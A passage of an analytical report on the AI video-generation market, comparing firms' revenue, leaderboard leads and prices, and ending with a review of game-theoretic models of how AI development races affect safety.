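The revenue figures vary in quality. Kling's parent, Kuaishou, is listed in Hong Kong and reports every quarter, but its announcement for the third quarter of 2026 gave no revenue for Kling, according to 凤凰网's *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026). The latest figure, for the second quarter, comes from DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. Start-ups tend to announce revenue when they raise money or pass a round number. Higgsfield, which sells video tools to creators and advertisers, did so in August, according to Dina's *Higgsfield Series B* (2026). For ByteDance's Seedance, the table uses a stockbroker's estimate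 quoted in 铑科技's *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026).

Dashes mark missing figures. The yearly figure for Kling is its second-quarter revenue times four, at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Product or company | On sale since | Latest revenue figure | Users claimed | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia (AI presenters) | 2019 | ARR $146m (estimate, April 2026) | — | — | Sacra |
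| HeyGen (AI presenters) | 2022 | ARR above $200m (June 2026) | — | — | 钛媒体 |
| Runway | May 2023 | ARR above $200m (September 2026) | 60m | $5.3bn (February 2026) | 钛媒体 |
| Pika | December 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| PixVerse | January 2024 | — | — | — (raised about $450m by July 2026) | 新华网 |
| Luma | June 2024 | — | — | Above $4bn (November 2025) | 钛媒体 |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | July 2024 | About $510m a year (second quarter of 2026) | 100m | $18bn (2026) | DoNews, 新华网 |
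| Hailuo (MiniMax) | September 2024 | — | — | — | — |
| Higgsfield (mainly an aggregator) | Spring 2025 | Run rate $700m (August 2026) | — | $5.4bn (August 2026) | Dina |
| Veo (Google) | April 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| Seedance (ByteDance) | June 2025 | Run rate about $1.7bn (estimate, May 2026) | — | — | 铑科技 |

Outside estimates can be badly out of date in a market that grows this fast. In April, Sacra put HeyGen's ARR at $95 million. HeyGen said in June that its ARR had passed $200 million after doubling in eight months, so it must have been about $100 million the previous October. The figure for Synthesia comes from the same list and may also be too low.

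### A rank correlation

Six of the eleven have both an entry date and a revenue figure. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It suits these data because it uses only the order of the firms, so it matters less that one figure is ARR and another a run rate. For *n* firms, where *d* is the difference between a firm's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

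The result is 1 if each later entrant has less revenue than the one before, −1 if each has more, and close to 0 if entry order and revenue are unrelated.

| Firm | Entry rank (1 = earliest) | Revenue rank (1 = largest) | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| HeyGen | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Runway | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Kling | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Higgsfield | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
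| Seedance | 6 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The squared rank differences add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 68) ÷ (6 × 35) = −0.94. HeyGen ranks above Runway because it announced $200 million about three months earlier, and swapping the two would make ρ exactly −1. If Synthesia earned more than both, ρ would be −0.77.

Later entrants appear to earn much more, but the six firms are not a fair sample of everyone who entered. If they were, and entry order had nothing to do with revenue, a revenue ranking this close to the exact reverse of entry order would occur by chance only once in 120 times.

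The firms also sell different things. Without the two presenter firms and Higgsfield, only Runway, Kling and Seedance are left. Their revenue order is the reverse of their entry order, so ρ is −1. But three firms can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in six.

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem, because firms with poor sales have little reason to announce them. Sora went on sale in December 2024 and now earns nothing. Adding it to the three model developers changes ρ from −1 to −0.4. If we guess that Pika, PixVerse, Luma and Hailuo also earn less than Runway, and count them as tied, ρ for all eight developers would be −0.06, or practically no relationship.

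Three years after the first company began selling a general video model, at least two later entrants have higher revenue than it does, but the data can't establish that waiting leads to higher revenue.

### Runway, the first seller

Sacra's *Runway vs. OpenAI* estimated Runway's annual recurring revenue at $25 million at the end of 2023 and $84 million in 2024. It attributed much of the growth to the Gen-3 model, which attracted independent filmmakers. Other companies also built on Runway's technology. When Runway opened Gen-3 to outside software in 2024, it required their products to carry a "Powered by Runway" banner, according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*. Runway also agreed to build a custom model for the film studio Lionsgate.

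Runway's growth then slowed. Sacra now estimates that its ARR rose 37% in 2025 to $96 million, which implies about $70 million at the end of 2024 instead of the earlier figure of $84 million. Runway had reportedly aimed to finish 2025 at $300 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so if Sacra is right, it reached about a third of its target. Google opened Veo to customers and ByteDance launched Seedance that same year, but Runway might have missed such an ambitious target even without these competitors.

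Runway's sales rose sharply in 2026. On 8 May, co-chief executive Anastasis Germanidis wrote that the company had added more than $40 million of ARR since the start of April, 钛媒体 reported. ARR passed $200 million by September, and Specter, citing the news site Techmeme, reported that the co-chief executive expected more than $350 million by the end of the year.

Runway's rapid growth in the spring may not have lasted. Sacra estimates that its ARR reached $100 million in April and $200 million in August. If Runway started the quarter at about $100 million, it added the first $40 million in less than six weeks and the other $60 million in roughly three or four months, at about half the pace. That would still be fast growth. The comparison depends on Sacra's April estimate being roughly accurate.

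Runway's customers seem to spend more over time. *The Next Phase of Enterprise Video Generation* (Holcombe, 2026) gives a net revenue retention of over 300%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, as a group, now pay more than three times what they paid then. This figure is unlikely to cover all of Runway's customers and probably covers only business accounts. Sacra's estimates put ARR a year earlier at between $70 million and $96 million. Tripling that gives $210 million to $288 million from existing customers alone, which is more than the roughly $200 million Runway reported in total.

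Holcombe, Runway's chief revenue officer, also writes that "No single model-only provider holds a durable lead for long." This is a surprising claim from the first company to sell these models, although Runway has started reselling other developers' models and so has an interest in making it. Since July, Runway has offered a router that picks among its own and other developers' models for each job by quality, cost and speed. Sacra notes that the wider choice makes Runway's service more useful but risks making its own models less important.

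Runway has not published how much of its revenue comes from clips made with its own models, so $200 million is weak evidence of what its head start in building them was worth. The head start may have been more valuable for gaining customers. Holcombe attributes nearly all of Runway's growth in Japan, now its largest market in Asia, to teams that had built Runway into their work before it had any commercial presence there. That fits the theory that customers can become tied to an interface while the models behind it change, though sales executives tend to favor this kind of account.

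Starting early was expensive. 钛媒体 puts Runway's total funding at about $860 million, and Sacra puts it at about $1.05 billion. HeyGen reached the same ARR after raising roughly $74 million and spending only about $25 million of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Runway, because HeyGen's talking presenters are a narrower product than Runway's whole scenes and presumably much cheaper to develop. Still, Boulding and Christen would have expected a pioneer to have high costs.

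Runway is now trying to enter another market early. It released its first world model in December 2025 and a second in September 2026, along with Praxis-1, a model for controlling robots. Germanidis told The Information that he expects real-time video for robots and games to eventually bring in far more than footage for film studios. Luma is in talks with robot and car companies, and Google has its own world model, Genie. Runway did not break down its $200 million by business, so outsiders can't tell whether its world models earn significant revenue yet.

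### Higgsfield and revenue counted twice

Higgsfield launched its current service about two years after Runway's first models went on sale, and it grew much faster. Its run rate rose from about $20 million in August 2025 to $700 million a year later, according to Dina. Sacra had estimated the run rate at $300 million in April 2026, so it apparently more than doubled in about four months.

Higgsfield mainly sells access to other developers' models and adds its own editing tools and templates. As an aggregator, it can offer a better model as soon as the developer makes it available, without paying to train it. This may be the clearest case in AI video of a follower benefiting from other companies' spending. But those developers can also raise their prices or withhold their next model, and Higgsfield would have little to replace it with.

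Adding aggregators' revenue to developers' revenue can count some money twice. Suppose an advertiser pays an aggregator $100 for clips, and the aggregator pays the model's developer $60. If the aggregator reports the full price, the two companies report a total of $160, although the advertiser spent only $100. Some resellers report only their commission, which would be $40 here, making the total $100. It is not clear which method was used for Higgsfield's $700 million.

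If Higgsfield passed on half of its revenue, it would keep $350 million a year, still well above Runway's total. It would have to pass on more than 71% to fall below $200 million. But Runway's figure probably includes some resale too, so a fair comparison would reduce both companies' figures.

Investors seem to value Higgsfield's revenue less than Runway's or Kling's. They valued the company at under eight times its run rate, compared with about 26 times ARR for Runway and 36 times for Kling. Payments to model developers and doubts about whether such rapid growth can last would each explain part of the gap. The valuations also date from different months. When investors valued Runway at $5.3 billion in February, its ARR was about half what it was in September.

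Resale also makes entry dates less meaningful. When an advertiser buys a Kling clip through Runway, the payment counts towards the revenue of both Runway, which entered in 2023, and Kling's developer, which entered in 2024. Finding out whether early models did better would require sales figures for each model, regardless of which company took the payment.

### Kling's slower growth

Kuaishou opened Kling to the public a little over a year after Runway's first models went on sale. By March 2026, Kling's ARR was close to $500 million, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhuanet. Revenue rose from more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter to more than 850 million in the second. DoNews reports that stockbrokers expected third-quarter revenue of about 850 million yuan.

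Growth may have stalled earlier than these quarterly figures imply. An ARR of $500 million is about 830 million yuan a quarter, so Kling was already selling at almost its second-quarter pace in March. If the brokers were right, it was still selling at about that pace in September, and revenue had been nearly flat for six months. Exchange rates and differences between ARR and booked revenue could hide a modest rise, but are unlikely to hide another doubling.

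Competition is one likely reason, since Seedance 2.5 came out at the end of July and Kling 4.0 did not open to everyone until mid-October. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told investors in November that sales had risen since then and that the number of users and the average amount paid had grown, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). He gave no amounts. The fourth-quarter results will be the first real test of whether a new model can restart Kling's growth.

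Investors had already agreed to put nearly $3 billion into Kling, in a deal that closed on 30 October and left Kuaishou with about 68% of the business. Alibaba's cloud company was one of the investors. Alibaba develops its own video models, and this summer it led funding rounds for the makers of Vidu and PixVerse. Even a company that knows the technology well was evidently not ready to back only one developer.

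In November, Kuaishou reported a third-quarter loss of 960 million yuan ($144 million), after a profit of 4.5 billion yuan a year earlier. Its shares fell 11.3% the next day, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss*. Kling explains only part of the pressure on sales and profit, though DoNews traced both to it. Kuaishou's operating result worsened by 5.9 billion yuan. Research and development spending, which the finance chief said had grown mainly because of Kling, rose by 1.5 billion yuan, about a quarter of that amount. Gross profit fell by 4.2 billion yuan, as advertising revenue dropped by 11% and live-streaming revenue by 19%. Some of Kling's computing costs may be part of the fall in gross profit, so its share of the decline could be higher.

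Without the extra research spending, Kuaishou would have made an operating profit of about 900 million yuan instead of a loss of 635 million. DoNews puts Kling's loss for 2025 at about 1.9 billion yuan. Kuaishou also planned 26 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, more than twice the previous year's, mostly on computing for Kling and its other large models. It has now spent most of that and intends to rent more of the chips Kling uses in future. Kling's revenue is more than twice Runway's, but nobody has shown that it makes a profit.

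### How large is Seedance's share?

Chinese articles often credit Seedance with over 80% of the market. 铑科技 attributes this figure to a tracker called AI普瑞斯, which measured shares of daily spending and put Kling at about 14%. The 铑科技 article does not specify whose spending was measured or in which country.

The share is hard to reconcile with either worldwide or Chinese revenue. If Kling's $500 million a year were 14% of worldwide sales, the whole market would be worth about $3.6 billion and Seedance's share at least $2.9 billion. Orient Securities, the broker, estimates only $1.7 billion. Higgsfield's $700 million would also have to fit into the 6% or less left for everyone else, which is impossible even allowing for substantial double counting.

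The tracker's shares fit the revenue figures no better if they cover only China. About 70% of Kling's revenue comes from abroad, which leaves $150 million at home. If that were 14% of the Chinese market, Seedance would earn around $860 million there. It would need to earn about the same amount abroad to reach the broker's figure, although ByteDance had paused Seedance 2.0's overseas launch after a complaint from Disney. The tracker may have followed a particular platform or a group of studios, but that is a guess.

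The other common claim is that Seedance has a "penetration" of almost 95% in short dramas. DoNews repeats the figure without saying who measured it. Penetration usually means the share of producers that use a product at all. If 95 of 100 studios use Seedance for some scenes, 60 of them could also use Kling, and the 95% would not show how they divide their spending. The article is careless in at least one other place, where it presents the nearly 90% growth of a service called Wanqing as Kling's. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) describes Wanqing as Kuaishou's platform for running AI models in general.

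Seedance probably earns more than Kling, since the broker's estimate would have to be more than three times too high for Kling to be ahead. But the evidence is far too weak to support the claim that Seedance has 80% or 95% of "the market".

### Owning a video platform

Owning a video platform might explain who earns most, if entry date does not. ByteDance and Kuaishou, the two model developers with the highest revenue figures, both own a large one, as does Google. Sacra counts their training data as an advantage over OpenAI. For each company, that data amounts to around 1,000 terabytes of new video a day, along with records of what people watch.

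Owning a platform also helps with distribution. ByteDance offers Seedance inside its own editing apps, where users can rework scenes from films that ByteDance has licensed, including several by the Hong Kong director Stephen Chow. By the summer, users were making more than 100,000 clips a day from these templates, according to 铑科技. A start-up could build the same feature, but it would have to find an audience and persuade the films' owners to license them.

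Kling fits this explanation less well. Kuaishou's main app is in China, while most of Kling's revenue comes from other countries, so the app can't be bringing in most of its paying customers. Kuaishou's videos may still have improved the model. Kling did not prevent a fall in the time each user spent on the app in the third quarter, when the app had more users than ever.

Other cases weaken the link between owning a video platform and commercial success. Meta owns Instagram and Facebook but never turned its early video model into a product. Higgsfield, HeyGen and Runway own no video platform, and each earns at least $200 million a year. Platform owners also tend to be rich. ByteDance plans capital spending of about 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou. With so few companies to compare, it is impossible to separate the benefit of owning an audience from the benefit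 of being able to buy more chips.

### Short dramas, price and professional customers

Demand from short-drama makers is a good explanation for the timing of Seedance's growth. The average daily number of active short dramas on Kuaishou rose by more than 350% between January and September 2026, according to 第一财经. Advertising spending by content companies on the platform more than doubled in a year. Kunlun's AI short-drama business had passed $700 million in ARR by the end of June, according to 新华网. This income goes to a company that shows the dramas, not to a model developer, but it helps pay for more production.

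Short dramas need speech and characters whose faces stay the same from scene to scene. No developer could have sold a video model that provided both in 2023, however early it entered the market. Seedance was suitable when demand arrived, which is not the same as being first or waiting for its own sake. Short dramas explain less about Runway's results, because its best-known customers are American companies and film studios.

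Seedance leads Kling even though it seems to cost more. When 铑科技 compared their 1080p clips on LibTV, a Chinese platform for making AI video, Kling used fewer credits and produced better skin and lighting. Seedance was better at matching lips to speech and keeping track of several people in a scene. This was one reviewer's test on one platform, but it suggests drama producers will pay more for a clip they don't have to remake.

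The main thing the surviving companies have in common is professional customers. Kling's revenue comes from businesses that connect to it through their own software and from professional creators who subscribe. Synthesia and HeyGen sell to businesses, and Runway credits business customers with much of its recent growth. Sora depended far more on people making clips for fun. Professionals already have budgets for video. Holcombe describes a financial company that made a television advertisement for a few thousand dollars, when such advertisements used to cost it more than $5 million.

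Higgsfield made that shift quickly, with businesses bringing in less than a quarter of its revenue in January and most of it by August. If its run rate was about $200 million at the start of the year, as Sacra's estimates imply, annualized revenue from businesses grew from less than $50 million to more than $350 million, accounting for at least $300 million of the $500 million total increase. But Higgsfield reached its first $200 million mostly by selling to individual creators, so business customers don't explain its early growth.

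## How long a lead in video quality lasts

Customers who buy a lot of video have reason to switch when a better model appears, so a developer's sales may depend more on how long its model stays ahead than on when it entered the market. The most useful public evidence on quality comes from websites where viewers compare clips without knowing which model made them. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs one that developers often quote, and Arena, formerly LMArena, runs another.

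### How votes become ratings

Under Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, two models each make a clip, normally ten seconds long, from the same prompt. An evaluator watches at least eight seconds of each clip, without seeing the models' names, and picks one. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails these checks. It keeps separate leaderboards for silent clips, clips with sound and edited clips, and also separates clips made from text alone from clips that start from an image.

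The company converts the votes into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, the expected share of viewers who prefer A is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A has 1,130 points and B has 1,100, the exponent is −30/400, or −0.075, and 10 to that power is about 0.84. P is then 1/1.84, or 54%, so 54 viewers in 100 would choose A. If the site compared only these two models, it would need roughly 500 votes before a 54% result was clearly more than luck.

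| Gap in points | Viewers in 100 who prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 |
| 30 | 54 |
| 100 | 64 |
| 200 | 76 |
| 400 | 91 |

Only the gaps between ratings from the same leaderboard and date are meaningful. Seedance 2.0 had 1,191 points in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* on 24 August 2026, and 1,121 two months later in the company's *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Its score fell because the company had changed which model it fixes at 1,000 points, from Seedance 1.5 Pro to Kling 3.0 Pro. Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro barely changed, from 119 points in August to 121 in October.

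The prompts and voters change too. Public votes counted towards the silent ratings until the end of 2025, but now only votes from screened evaluators count.

### Who held first place

There are too few dated rankings from 2024 to tell which model led at what time. The first change of leader with a firm date came on 26 February 2025, when Google's Veo 2 overtook Sora and Kling 1.5 Pro, according to CGWORLD (2025). One of those two had presumably led until then.

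The ranking of models changed often over the following months. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, Batuhan Taskaya, a founder of the aggregator fal, put the half-life of the top five video models at about 30 days through mid-2025, meaning that half of them had dropped out of the top five after a month. Fal sells access to many models, so it benefits if customers believe they need more than one.

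The dates available from October 2025 onward are enough to estimate how long each lead lasted on the silent text-to-video board. Kling AI announced on 2 October that Kling 2.5 Turbo was first. On 1 December, Runway (2025) announced that Gen-4.5 had taken the lead with 1,247 points. Grok Imagine 1.0, the model described in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, came out in January 2026 and debuted at the top, ahead of Gen-4.5.

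By 6 April, Seedance 2.0 led with 1,274 points, according to Magic Hour's *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026). Dora's *Why Is HappyHorse-1.0 Suddenly #1 on Video Leaderboard?* (2026) reports that HappyHorse-1.0, a model with no named developer, replaced it a day or two later. Artificial Analysis later listed HappyHorse-1.0 under Alibaba. The model was still first on the leaderboard for video without audio on 16 June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

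| Leader | Earliest date in first place | Next known leader | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 2 October 2025 | Gen-4.5 | About 59 days at most |
| Gen-4.5 | 30 November 2025 | Grok Imagine 1.0 | 32 to 62 days |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 95 days at most |
| Seedance 2.0 | March or early April 2026 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 38 days at most |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 7 or 8 April 2026 | Not known | At least 69 days |

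The median lead is 62 days, using the longest possible length for each of the first four. HappyHorse's lead had already passed 62 days by June, so its end date does not affect the median.

The true median lead is probably shorter, because some leaders may be missing. Veo 3 was second when Gen-4.5 took the lead, according to GMT Eight's *Runway Unveils New AI Video Model Gen 4.5* (2025), so Veo 3 had probably passed Kling 2.5 Turbo before then. Kling 3.0 came out in February 2026, and by June it was 17 points above Grok's model. Kling 3.0 may have led for a few weeks before Seedance 2.0 arrived.

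A model can stay competitive for much longer than it stays first. Seedance 2.0 came out in March and was still within 19 points of the top of the image-to-video board with sound in late October. Sora 2 Pro fell faster, from seventh at the start of December to 19th by the time OpenAI announced its closure in March, as *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported. But a low rank can exaggerate the difference in quality. On the June board with sound, Sora 2 Pro was 13th but only 27 points behind the third-place model, so about 54 viewers in 100 would have preferred that model to Sora 2 Pro.

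By October, no model clearly led the image-to-video board with sound any longer. MiniMax H3 was first with 1,140 points and the seventh-ranked model had 1,121, which means 53 viewers in 100 would prefer MiniMax H3, and the margins of error overlapped. A month later, the Chinese start-up Sand.ai took first place on the image-to-video board with MAGI-2, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). MAGI-2's average rating over four boards was 152 points higher than that of the preview version Sand.ai had released three months earlier, in August, so about 71 viewers in 100 would prefer the new version.

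The two sites often disagree. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) listed Google models in the first three places on 12 December and no Runway model in the top nine, less than two weeks after Runway's Gen-4.5 led on Artificial Analysis. Google was still first on LMArena's list on 6 March, according to Arena (2026), so its lead lasted at least 84 days. By 12 May, ByteDance was first on Arena. OpenAI's best model was fourth, although Sora 2 Pro had been 19th on Artificial Analysis in March. Different prompts, voters or rules on sound could each explain why the rankings differ.

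Positions on Arena have also changed quickly since then. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three in early September, 凤凰网 reported, but had fallen to eighth by mid-November. Google regained first place on 5 November with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, according to DoNews.

### Prices per second

In October 2025, Kling AI charged nearly 30% less for a clip from Kling 2.5 Turbo than for one from the previous version. Several developers have since cut the prices of existing models. The table shows Artificial Analysis' per-minute list prices converted to US dollars per second.

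| Model | 16 June 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 Pro | $0.34 | $0.34 | $0.17 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.12 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | $0.16 | $0.16 | $0.12 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | — | $0.14 | $0.25 |

Some newer models cost as much as older ones or more. ByteDance charges about 50% more for Seedance 2.5 than for Seedance 2.0, according to 钛媒体. The listed price of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 also rose, though a change in the default settings could be the reason. Grok Imagine 1.0 cost 7 cents a second when it took first place in January, about the same as the 0.5 yuan a second that MAGI-2 cost in November. The improvement over those ten months was mostly in what customers got for the money, since MAGI-2 makes 30-second clips with sound at 1080p.

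Price is now a poor predictor of how a model will do in a blind vote. Among the seven models nearly tied in October, prices ranged from about 4 cents per second of video for FLUX 3 Max to 57 cents for Seedance 2.5. FLUX 3 Max produced clips at a lower resolution, 720p, which accounts for some of the difference.

List prices also leave out the cost of failed attempts. 钛媒体 cites a stockbroker's report that about 20% of clips were previously usable on the first try, compared with up to 90% for Seedance 2.0. At a 20% success rate, a model that costs 10 cents a second costs 50 cents per usable second. Seedance 2.0 cost 15 cents a second in August, or about 17 cents per usable second if 90% of its clips are usable. A better model can therefore save more money than a price cut for a customer who has to throw away most clips.

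### What a ten-second vote leaves out

These votes hardly measure much of the progress in Seedance 2.5. In October it was only 17 points above Seedance 2.0, which means about 52 in 100 viewers would prefer the newer model. But ByteDance Seed had doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds, and users could extend a clip several times or edit it at a chosen moment. Evaluators can't judge most of these changes from ten seconds of video made from one prompt or one starting image. Artificial Analysis tests editing on a separate leaderboard.

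Film studios need even more. 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026) points out that a 90-minute film has hundreds or thousands of shots, and that its characters and lighting have to match across them. The article is about Utopai, a film company that reached second place on the text-to-video leaderboard in September with a customised version of MiniMax H3. Utopai did not have to train a model from scratch, which is another reason to expect short leads.

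Which model is best also depends on the job. DoNews tested four models in November and preferred Seedance 2.5 for a fight scene and for changing emotions. Wan 3.0 was best at copying objects from reference pictures, and Kling 4.0 was most accurate at showing a set of swinging steel balls. The test relied on one reviewer and a few clips per model, but the venture capital firm a16z also argues that video models are specialising. a16z invests in AI companies and would benefit from a market with many winners.

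The ratings do not measure speed or whether a customer can safely publish the clip, which depends on the developer's licences and on copyright law.

Benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE gives a model zero for any prompt it cannot complete, including those its content filter blocks. 凤凰网 reported that this lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash in October. MiniMax H3 came first with 71.46 points, and Seedance 2.5 got 64.63. Artificial Analysis rates an editing model only on the prompts it completes. SuperCLUE's rule suits customers who need the clip, but it also gives developers a reason to loosen their filters.

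Developers can choose when to enter a ranking, and they advertise the result when it is good. PixVerse announced that its V5.6 model ranked second in the world. By June, V5.6 was 20th of 23 on the leaderboard for text-to-video with sound, though PixVerse may have been citing the leaderboard for video without sound. Artificial Analysis also accepts models that are not yet on sale. HappyHorse-1.0 had no paid API during its ten weeks in first place, so Alibaba got the publicity before it had to serve much demand.

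### Rankings and revenue

Runway's revenue did not follow its ranking closely. Gen-4.5 was first in December 2025 and for at least part of January, but by Sacra's estimates Runway's ARR barely rose between then and April. It grew quickly only after that, long after Gen-4.5 had lost first place. Some of the later growth may have come from business customers who chose Runway during its lead but signed contracts afterward.

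Investors do not seem to have put much weight on quality rankings either. In August 2025, Runway and Luma were in talks to raise money while their models trailed Chinese ones in Artificial Analysis's rankings, according to The Information.

Kling is a somewhat better fit for the idea that quality affects revenue. Its sales grew quickly through the winter, when Kling 2.5 Turbo and then Kling 3.0 were at or near the top of the rankings, and stalled after March as newer models overtook Kling 3.0. By late October, Kling 3.0 Pro was 18th of 23 on the leaderboard for image-to-video with sound. Kuaishou halved that model's list price some time after late August.

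## Models and studies of how races affect safety

If rivals can overtake a model within about two months, its developer has reason to hurry, but testing and safeguards take time. Researchers have studied this conflict mostly with formal models, nearly all of which concern AI far more dangerous than a video generator. An experiment with race games and a large study of competing scientists provide some empirical evidence.

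### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

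A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A higher µ means that capability matters more compared with cutting corners.

Suppose µ is 2, *e* is 1, team A's capability is 1.3 and team B's is 1.0. How careful the teams are depends on what they know.

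If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each weighs two effects of lowering its safety *s* by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The two effects balance when

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

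Here that is 2 ÷ 2, so both teams take full precautions and A wins safely.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1), which in this example is half its capability. A chooses 0.65 and B chooses 0.5. A still wins, but with a 35% risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, A must choose a safety level at which B gains nothing by undercutting it. That level is A's lead divided by *e*, or 0.3, so the risk is 70%. If *e* were 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.6. B could then win only by setting its own safety below 0.3, for an expected payoff of less than 0.3, while letting A win would give it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

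Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that expects to lose risks little by cutting corners. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. When hostility and µ are both low, the race can be safer if teams know their rivals' capabilities than if they know only their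 own.

### Leaders, laggards and regulation

The teams in that model choose once and do not know how their safety measures might improve. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait while they learn to use a new military technology more safely. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky version unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close behind is willing to use it, so the shared risk falls if that state catches up. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies the opposite when capabilities are public, because the winner takes no safety precautions if the teams are exactly tied.

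When states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, safety research that makes those technologies safer also encourages states to use them, which can cancel some or all of the safety benefit. OpenAI gave better safety systems as its reason for opening DALL·E, its early image generator, to more people, which is a mild commercial example of the same effect.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when rules would improve a race. In their model, careless teams work *v* times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability *p*. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

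In a short race, the final prize matters much more than income along the way. If everyone is careless, they reach the prize *v* times as fast but lose it with probability *p*. The group therefore does better by being careful only if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33% when careless teams work one and a half times as fast.

Individual teams have more reason to be careless, because a careless team wins the whole prize against a careful rival instead of half. Against an even mix of careful and careless rivals, a careless team earns three times as much as a careful one, before accounting for speed and setbacks. Teams therefore become careful only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78% in this example.

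Rules help when the risk is between 33% and 78%. At higher risk, teams are careful without rules, and at lower risk, rules make teams worse off by slowing them down. In a long race, where steady income matters more than a distant prize, carelessness disappears if setbacks or the chance of being caught are great enough, though under some conditions the group would gain from taking more risks.

Han and colleagues found similar results when the racing teams share the losses from a setback. But they measured welfare by the teams' average payoff. If carelessness also hurt people outside the race, rules would presumably help at lower levels of risk too.

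### Newer models of restraint

A race between companies that care only about profit does not always end in recklessness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

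If this risk is low, the firms race at full speed. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make restraint easier.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about how information about rivals affects safety. They find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The disagreement comes partly from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team decides once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so openness also makes it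 easier to deter them from abandoning restraint.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons AI labs go too fast. Each lab wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, but they would take 69 months under a shared limit on research.

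Gan attributes 65% of the extra catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize if racing carries a 75% risk, or 44% if it carries a 25% risk. Each figure is the average from two methods of calculation. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, and the percentages depend heavily on that assumption. They therefore don't measure how strongly real labs respond to competition.

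In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, and one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that slows all of them. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the risk from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common limit on research.

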